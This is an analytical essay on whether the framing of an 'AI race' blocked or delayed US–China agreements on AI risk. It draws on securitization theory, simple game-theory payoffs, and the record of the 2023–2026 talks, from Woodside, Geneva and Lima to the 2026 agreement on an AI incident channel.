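# Would the United States and China Have Agreed on AI Risk Without the Race Framing? How to Judge the Counterfactual

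## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments have talked on and off since 2023 about the technology's risks. Those risks include the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, failures in military systems that a rival mistakes for an attack, and the loss of human control over machines more capable than people. For most of that time the talks produced modest results, though the two governments reached some agreements in 2026. Over the same years, American politicians and company leaders have described AI as a race that the United States must win against China. Some scholars and journalists argue that the two countries would have agreed on more, or sooner, if leaders had not presented AI as a contest with a dangerous rival.

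The question is about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without the talk of a race, so any test has to be indirect. It also needs exact terms, because "race", "security" and "agreement" each have several meanings in this debate, and the answer depends on which meanings are used.

### The claim and its rivals

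Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who works on the governance of advanced AI, has made the claim for longer than most. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the rhetoric of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that the winner-takes-all nature of the narrative about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI". AGI means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks.

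Two other versions of the claim appear in Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international governance work at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting remarked that the Plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

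Sacks's story is useful because it gives a mechanism, in which American words weaken the people on the Chinese side who would have to win support for a deal at home. But it is one remark at one meeting, and it doesn't show that any particular deal was achievable. These sources also aren't fully independent of each other, since much of the Transformer article is based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

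The blocking view is that race framing prevented or delayed agreements the two countries would otherwise have reached. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives probably the fullest account of how this could work in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that when governments treat AI as a competition, speed comes first, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and each side reads the other's precautions as offensive moves. A leader who proposes cooperation then seems to concede an advantage. Something like this happened to Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026. Transformer reports that when he called for international cooperation at a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Yet an official who uses harsh language may still be willing to talk. The same article describes Treasury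 Secretary Scott Bessent, who had publicly objected to any other nation setting the global standard, as the likely leader of official AI talks with China.

According to the symptom view, race framing reflects a rivalry that would have limited agreement whatever words anyone used. The clearest scholarly basis for this view comes from Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto who died in 2023. In his dissertation abstract, on the page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that whether states act against threats to humankind depends mainly on consensus or rivalry among the great powers. He was writing about such threats in general, but a tribute by Lecavalier (2023) lists AI that escapes human intentions among the dangers his work covered. A more skeptical version of the view is possible for China in particular. In discussing the World AI Cooperation Organization that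 China's premier proposed in July 2025, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls the proposals familiar and says "the institutional architecture is the point". If Beijing's main interest is in who hosts the rule-making, gentler American language would not have achieved much.

The enabling view, that threat language gets leaders' attention and so helps agreements come about, has fewer committed defenders. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* comes close, arguing that states with fundamentally different world views have still found ways to deal with shared threats such as ozone depletion, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. But the essay says self-interest makes cooperation possible, which is a weaker claim than saying alarm does. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,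 proposed a related but much more aggressive idea. He wanted the United States to build so clear a lead that China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in exchange for non-interference and a share of the benefits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would not attack first and that a victorious Washington would still care about safety.

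Much of the disagreement between the blocking and symptom views comes down to what kind of game the two countries are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Some made-up numbers show what hangs on this. Let $p$ be the probability that one country assigns to the other's restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint while the other side races 1. Then

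- restraint is worth $3p + 1(1-p) = 2p + 1$;
- racing is worth $4p + 2(1-p) = 2p + 2$.

Racing has the higher expected payoff for every $p$, the probability that the other country shows restraint, so reassuring words achieve nothing unless the players expect to meet repeatedly, which leaves room for cooperation. If mutual restraint is instead worth 4 and racing alone 3, restraint is worth $3p + 1$ and racing $p + 2$, so restraint is better once $p$ exceeds one half. Language could then matter a great deal, because two countries that both prefer a deal can end up racing if each has heard the other promise to win.

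Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own premises, that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for everyone in it. By their argument, a leader who fully believed the race story would have a reason to cooperate, which is a problem for the blocking view.

### Securitization

All three views are claims about the effects of presenting something as a threat. The standard theory of how that works is securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker with some standing, such as a minister, a general or perhaps a chief executive, securitizes an issue by declaring that it threatens the survival of something valuable, called the "referent object". If an audience whose consent matters accepts the declaration,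 the speaker gains permission for measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency money, trade bans and the suspension of ordinary rules.

Buzan and his co-authors treat security talk as an act and not just a description. They compare it to a promise or a bet, in which "by saying the words, something is done" (the passage appears in an introduction to the theory at E-International Relations). This does not imply that the threat is imaginary. A real danger can go for decades without being treated as a security issue, and governments can spend heavily on an invented one.

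Under the audience condition, a claim is only an attempt at securitization until somebody with power accepts it. In January 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. The advertisement alone did not securitize AI, so a count of race slogans cannot measure how securitized AI was.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies the scheme to American AI companies. The speakers are company heads and investors, and the audience is the US national security and regulatory apparatus. The country and its values are presented as in danger, and the measures include public support for infrastructure and relief from unwanted regulation. Werner adds that Chinese leaders hear these claims too, and can take them as a threat. If they believed that whoever comes second will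 be permanently subjugated, as the companies say, the sensible responses would be to catch up or to stop the front-runner by force.

### Two framings, and three ways to remove them

Race framing is securitization in which the rival country's progress in AI is the threat and staying ahead is the answer. In shared-danger framing, the technology itself, or its misuse by third parties, threatens both countries. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion along nearly the same line. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the developers of superintelligence could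 control it. A third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power, so its members have little reason to securitize AI.

In practice, speakers mix the framings. Aschenbrenner, for example, argued that the danger of uncontrolled AI was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

Securitization theory offers an explanation, older than the current debate, for why the race framing has found a larger audience in Washington. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recall that the theory had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups easily construct each other as threats, and because speakers who appeal to something larger, such as humanity, struggle to find an audience. They introduced "macrosecuritization" for threat claims on a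 scale above the single state. The term covers the Cold War, so it is not a synonym for shared danger. Sears used it more narrowly for threats to humankind, and he called the recurrent inability of states to take extraordinary action against them "macrosecuritization failure". He argued that no world authority can speak or act for humanity's security, so the great powers decide collectively, and when they are rivals they mostly decide against such action.

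Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, finds something similar in nuclear policy. The strategic culture of rival powers has shaped the discourse of national security, and that discourse has obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole. This differs slightly from Sears's claim that the rivalry itself is the cause, because Lewis-Jones argues that the vocabulary growing out of the rivalry does some harm of its own. That leaves more room for the blocking view.

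The phrase "without securitized framing" therefore hides a choice. The fact that a counterfactual changes is its antecedent, and there are three candidates. The three views imply different things about each:

| What is removed | What leaders still hear | Blocking view | Symptom view | Enabling view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race framing only | AI endangers both countries | More agreement | About the same | Depends on which threat had won their attention |
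| Shared-danger framing only | The rival's AI is the threat | No more agreement, perhaps less | About the same | Less agreement |
| Both framings | AI is a matter of trade, industry and regulation | More agreement, if anyone raises the subject | About the same | Less agreement |

Critics of the race narrative nearly always mean the top row, in which leaders still hear that AI is dangerous but no longer hear that China is. Someone who doesn't want AI treated as a security issue at all is asking for the bottom row, which is close to what Wæver called desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary political bargaining. The top row would quite possibly have brought more agreement and the bottom row less, because presidents rarely spend summit time on industrial standards.

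A second ambiguity is whether "race framing" means only rhetoric or also policy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that the aggressive American approach to China has upset progress toward a global safety framework, and it counts efforts to slow Chinese firms as part of that approach as much as official rhetoric. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke likewise mention experts who blame export controls for making AI diplomacy harder. If the controls did the damage, softer rhetoric alone might have changed little.

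### How the race narrative took hold in Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles reacted at once. Transformer's account of the reaction begins with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project"; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American firms would make them fall behind Chinese competitors.

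The National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, moved the idea from lobbying into government. In its 2021 report, the commission called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Several people from the commission or close to it later held White House posts, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips. By the end of that administration, some officials had come to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

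Donald Trump's second administration kept the race framing but changed what winning meant. Several of its advisers doubted that AGI was near, and the White House AI adviser David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The AI Action Plan of July 2025, with the tagline "Winning the Race", proposed removing regulatory barriers and speeding up the building of data centres. But *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts that the same administration resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, which angered many national security experts. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

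Race framing was used to justify withholding chips and, a few years later, coexisted with selling them. This is some evidence against the simple view that the framing dictates policy. If chip sales were possible under race framing, an incident hotline might have been possible too.

### Is the framing American?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the narrative of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and Rendall and colleagues quote this judgement with approval. Most of the supporting evidence concerns what China has not done. Its AI+ Initiative, the broadest statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power,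 which a state-led push for AGI would need. Funding levels also support the judgement. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This is decent evidence that Beijing has not been sprinting toward AGI. The evidence is more mixed on whether Chinese leaders treat AI as a security matter. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that officials and companies in both countries use national security rhetoric to fend off regulation. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. China has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and Werner reads this as retaliation for American controls.

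Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, says the securitization of AI began in Washington. She also says that many in China see the American-led AI order as exclusive and believe that the talk of security hides an intent to contain China. That belief resembles a securitization in which the rival is the threat, though more because of its blockade than its models. Xiao adds that Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation, while the Western practice is to try to build trust through rules. If she is right, removing the American race framing might be necessary for some agreements but far from sufficient. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry in AI is inevitable for now, so they disagree with the symptom view about how much room that rivalry leaves for agreement.

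### What counts as an agreement

The room may differ from one kind of agreement to another. Four rising levels of agreement are worth separating:

1. Official talks, in which government representatives meet to discuss AI risk and commit themselves to little beyond meeting.
2. A joint statement, in which both governments put their names to a principle or an intention.
3. A channel for reporting incidents, with known contacts on each side and some duty or expectation to use it. Each government now has to reveal an embarrassment at a bad moment.
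4. Checked limits on development or use, under which each side gives up something it could have done and the other side can find out whether it really has.

Much of the argument about race framing doesn't distinguish between these levels. Xiao's proposals, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, belong to the first and third levels, and she calls strategic trust unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman want international control of ASI development, which belongs to the fourth. Abiri complains that the logic of competition reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle", which implies that race framing prevents stronger commitments but still allows joint statements. Agreement at the top level also faces an obstacle unrelated to rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues identify verification as a key issue, along with whether states would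 accept the monitoring it requires. A reader could consistently hold the blocking view about incident channels and the symptom view about verified limits.

### How to look for an answer

In 1991 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to support a claim that one thing caused another. A researcher can imagine the cause absent and use what is known about the people and pressures involved to work out what would have followed. The researcher can also compare real cases where the cause is absent with cases where it is present. The first method stays close to the events in question but adds no new observations, while the second adds observations from cases that differ from US–China AI diplomacy in many ways besides the framing. Either method can mislead, chiefly when other causes would have produced the same result. For AI diplomacy, the first method starts from the talks since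 2023. The second draws on other occasions when rivals cooperated: the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, and American dealings with China over climate, commercial hacking and fentanyl.

Five questions make such cases comparable. First, whom or what did leaders name as the threat? If they named the rival and still signed, race-like framing does not always block a deal. Second, what triggered the agreement? A crisis that frightened both sides supports the enabling view, while a general improvement in relations supports the symptom view. Third, what did each side give up? Governments may readily agree, under any framing, to a deal that requires them to give up nothing. Fourth, what could each side check? An agreement that needed no inspection is weak evidence about limits on AI development, which would need it. Fifth, how long did the agreement last? If cooperation stopped as soon as relations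 worsened over an unrelated issue, the rivalry was probably limiting it all along.

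## The AI talks of 2023 and 2024: Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open official talks on the dangers of AI. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved very little. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents endorsed a sentence about nuclear weapons that China had not been ready to accept at Woodside. The sequence is useful as evidence because the leaders, the American restrictions on chip sales to China, and Washington's description of the whole relationship as a competition all stayed the same.

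### Woodside, November 2023

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI. It commits the two governments to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", without giving specifics. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the same account in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result a modest deliverable and noted that the official Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. The presidents also renewed military contacts and cooperation against fentanyl, so the AI provision was part of a general repair of relations.

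Washington had apparently wanted more from the summit. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, earlier news reports indicated that the United States sought an agreement to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue about it. One newspaper ran a headline that the presidents were "set to pledge" a ban. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment correctly doubted that the two sides were ready for a formal agreement.

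The United States was asking China to match a pledge it had made alone in 2022, to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons. China's military had not done the same, as Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security pointed out in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. He called strict human control "a low bar to clear".

Race framing was present in American policy at this stage, though it was weaker in speeches. Biden told Xi that the two countries were in competition and that he would keep American technology from being used against American security, which is much milder than the "Winning the Race" slogan of 2025. But the chip controls, which the administration had updated only a month before the summit, rested on the premise that Chinese progress in advanced computing threatened the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China-US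 talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Chinese officials in Bangkok in January 2024 and then said publicly that more restrictions would follow.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two foreign ministers agreed in April 2024 to hold the first meeting, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America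 and Oceania, as co-chair. It also lists officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the Geneva talks were unlikely to settle anything about nuclear weapons.

American officials lowered expectations before the Geneva meeting. They told reporters that they wanted to discuss risk and safety "with an emphasis on advanced systems" and did not expect a joint statement, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). They also ruled out technical collaboration. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", one official said in Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. China had announced a looser agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of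 inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase that left room to discuss chips.

The Chinese delegation sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfer and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Washington had publicly refused both the day before.

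The most detailed account from inside the meeting appeared two years later in the Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four attendees. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, "almost theoretical", and quickly turned to export controls. Center described the meeting similarly in a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese side, though professional and courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

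Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times two separate explanations. He said Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap. He also said Beijing was not as "AGI-pilled" as Washington, so loss of control seemed abstract and hardly relevant to how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the second explanation. He thinks Chinese leaders know more about the risks, and care more about AGI, than they claim, and that China trails because it lacks computing power.

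Others blame the make-up of the delegations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also attributes the stalled meeting to a mismatch between the delegations, and recommends that each country pair senior officials with technical experts. This explanation is less damning than Center's, though China's choice of delegates may itself show how much Beijing cared about the subject.

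The Chinese record consists of official readouts and state media, with no published account by a named participant comparable to Center's. The English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an "in-depth, professional and constructive" exchange. It reports that the Chinese side called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". Nothing in it suggests that anyone dismissed a risk as theoretical. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported experts' complaint that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation, while Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), in China Daily, presented the meeting as a positive sign.

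The two governments' readouts barely overlap. The Americans reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but left out China's complaint about chip export controls. The Chinese readout includes that complaint but not the American accusation. The complaint is well attested, because the Chinese government announced it and American participants confirm it. The claim that Chinese officials dismissed the risk of losing control of AI is plausible but deserves less weight, because it rests on participants' memories, and the officials who have spoken about it under their own names are all Americans from one administration.

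Whether Geneva failed is also debatable. The Americans had said in advance that they expected no statement, and none was issued. Sullivan conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results, but said the two sides identified areas of risk that needed further work. A later commentary, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, describes the meeting as "setting up the table". On that reading, the Foreign Ministry treated AI much as it had treated climate, as a main area of cooperation that would help steady the relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialist channel for managing risk. If so, Beijing achieved part of its aim by taking part in the meeting.

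### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a regional summit in Peru, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, and agreed in general terms on the need to address AI risks and improve safety.

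Several news organizations reported a broader agreement than the official sentence describes. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that neither country would turn over control of the weapons to AI programs. heise online's *USA and China* reported that they had agreed to keep AI from controlling "nuclear weapons systems". The Los Angeles Times later wrote that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Besides the decision to fire, that term covers the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the computers that interpret their data, the planning of targets, and the communications that carry an order to the forces. The official sentence covers only the decision, so a military could use AI to judge whether missiles were on the way and still comply, even if the software was wrong, as long as a person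 then decided what to do. The Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser kept closer to the text, saying that humans and not AI should make decisions about nuclear use.

The sentence doesn't mention AI, but readers know that it concerns AI because it appears in the paragraph on AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit by writing "human control, instead of AI". Affirming a need is also weaker than making a promise about one's own forces.

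The two governments signed no common document, and each published its own account. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence but omits the clauses on AI risk and military AI. A few hours later the ministry released a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes all of them. Lima only just qualifies as a joint statement, the second of the four levels of agreement.

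In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan described the sentence modestly. He did not believe there was any imminent risk of someone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with strong AI industries being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

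He writes in a later essay that it took more than a year of negotiation to agree on a principle that hardly any reasonable person would dispute. He gives two reasons: Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral deal would set Beijing's position apart from Moscow's.

The chip dispute continued in the same meeting. Xi criticized the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning tight controls on a narrow set of technologies, and Biden defended it. Sullivan told reporters that the policy had protected national security and "enhanced our innovation edge", and that his team would urge its successors to continue it.

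### Texts agreed with other countries

The two governments also joined three multilateral texts on AI in these years. Two weeks before Woodside, both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Its signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and cooperate on policy, with each country free to choose its own rules. The declaration lists loss of control as a concern, so China had signed a text that raised this concern six months before its diplomats reportedly called it theoretical.

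In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by China, that encourages governments to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. An essay on Project Syndicate notes that the Chinese text calls for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI. Washington supported this wording while maintaining chip controls aimed at China, which suggests that the resolution required little. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

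China declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than 50 governments supported. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter noted that China had also refused that autumn to join a declaration from a conference in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches. Both refusals concerned military AI, while the texts China accepted in those months were civilian or very general. Lima was therefore a small but real shift in China's position, because Xi endorsed in a bilateral meeting a principle close to one his diplomats had just rejected in a group.

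### What the episode says about the three views

The race framing, the chip controls and the wider rivalry were present both in May, when Geneva produced no statement, and in November, when Lima produced one, so none of them can explain the difference on its own. Part of the explanation must be what changed between the two meetings. At Geneva the Americans asked mid-level officials to engage with a full range of dangers, including some from AI systems that did not yet exist. At Lima, after a year of preparation, they asked a head of state to endorse one principle about a danger that both militaries have understood for decades. Relations had also improved over that year, and Xi had a reason to leave a small success for Biden's successor.

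The strong form of the blocking view holds that race framing prevents any agreement. Lima is hard to reconcile with this, at least for joint statements, because the two presidents argued about chips and endorsed the sentence at the same meeting. A weaker form, in which the framing delays agreements and keeps them small, fits the evidence better, since China took more than a year to match a promise the United States had made in 2022.

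An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the blocking and symptom views equally likely, and a result like Lima has a probability of one half under the symptom view. If that probability is one tenth under the strong blocking view, Lima shifts the odds to five to one in favour of the symptom view. If it is also one half under the weak blocking view, the odds stay even.

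The limited evidence for the weak form comes mainly from Geneva. On this account, American controls and competitive talk would have made China suspicious, so that its delegation heard a safety proposal as another way of holding China back. The American readout may have added to that suspicion by naming China as a source of misuse after a meeting meant to be about common risks. But Sullivan said that Chinese officials are wary of *any* American proposal to limit a capability, and Russia's objections had nothing to do with talk of an AI race. Habitual suspicion of limits on any capability seems to come more from the rivalry than from the race framing, although the chip controls could well have deepened it.

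The blocking view may be stronger on the American side, where fewer people have looked for evidence of it. Before the Geneva meeting, American officials had excluded joint research, export controls and a joint statement. They may have done so partly because a softer position would have looked weak when Washington saw AI as a contest with China. But the published record doesn't show their reasons, and a government with ordinary security worries about a military rival might have set the same limits.

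The symptom view fits what happened, which was an inconclusive meeting followed by a statement that required neither side to give anything up and that neither could verify. But it would have fitted almost any modest outcome, so this is weak evidence for it. A substantial concession, such as an inspected limit on AI in early warning systems, would have counted against the view, but neither side offered one.

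On the enabling view, Geneva looks like a failed attempt at securitization under the shared-danger framing. The American speakers presented loss of control as a threat to both countries, and the Chinese officials did not accept it. Lima succeeded with a danger that neither side had to be persuaded of. This reading assumes that the Chinese officials were sincere. If they really found the risk abstract, more convincing evidence might have changed their response, but gentler American rhetoric probably would not have. If Remler is right that they were feigning indifference in order to bargain, Geneva supports the symptom view. Either way, Lima gives little support to the idea that alarm produces agreements, because no crisis preceded it and Sullivan denied that the danger was imminent.

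Other details do not help distinguish between the three views. China's protest over chips is expected under all of them. Diplomats would have used the polite adjectives in the readouts almost regardless of what happened, and the UN resolutions called for so little that they are compatible with any of the views.

The Trump administration did not continue the Biden administration's talks. Sullivan had told reporters in Lima that he had no assurances about what Trump would do. He says he advised the incoming team to pick up the dialogue, but that its approach was "far more laissez-faire" and it did not seem particularly interested. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave a different reason in 2026, when the two governments were considering resuming the talks. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal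 discussions with China because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. Sullivan's explanation, that the new officials were not worried enough about AI, fits the enabling view, while Mehta's comes close to stating the blocking view. Both may be true, but Mehta's is more direct evidence that the race framing kept American officials from holding talks.

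## The US–China AI agreements of 2026

The Trump administration let the official AI talks lapse when it took office in January 2025 and did not revive them until May 2026. The two governments had no separate channel for AI in the meantime, though they kept talking. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and their trade teams negotiated repeatedly. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang counted two meetings and five phone calls between the presidents since Trump's return to office.

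There is little evidence about why Washington abandoned the talks. Sullivan blames the new team's lack of interest, but that team dropped his work, so his account deserves some caution. It can still be tested. If Washington abandoned the talks because it wasn't worried about AI, a serious scare should have been enough to revive them. If it did so because it saw AI as a race, as Aalok Mehta's remark about American policymakers implies, the talks should have resumed only after the race framing faded. A serious scare came in 2026, while the race framing persisted.

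### Three summits and a speech

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, but the official record barely mentions the agreement on AI. Wang's briefing of 15 May lists eight fields for more exchanges, from agriculture to law enforcement, but not AI. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed beef imports but not AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that both governments' readouts also omit competition over technology.

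Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention a dialogue in public. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, then confirmed his remarks, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo's answer to a question on 19 May, in which he said the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue". It doesn't give a date or agenda for the dialogue, or the rank of the officials who would take part. This was a promise to reach the lowest of the four levels of agreement, official talks.

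The preparations had apparently been more specific. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the two sides had narrowed the possible topics to three risks, including unexpected failures or loss of control. If so, Beijing was willing to consider a danger that its delegation in Geneva had reportedly treated as theoretical.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced matching Chinese and American texts on AI. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". It also commits the two countries to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication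 channel* (2026), describes the dialogue in nearly identical sentences but calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and sets the next exchange "by November 2026".

"Super intelligence" here is just Trump's word for AI, which he prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Its use doesn't mean that the governments agreed to discuss machines far beyond human ability. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows why a claim of agreement in one government's text needs checking against the other's.

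Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, as if one had already happened. The earlier exchange may be the meetings in New York before the summit, where economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Economic officials had taken up a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. Because the same people discuss AI incidents and tariffs, it is easier to strike bargains that link the two, but the safety talks may also be more exposed to a trade dispute.

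CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concludes that the September summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts valued the summit mainly for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

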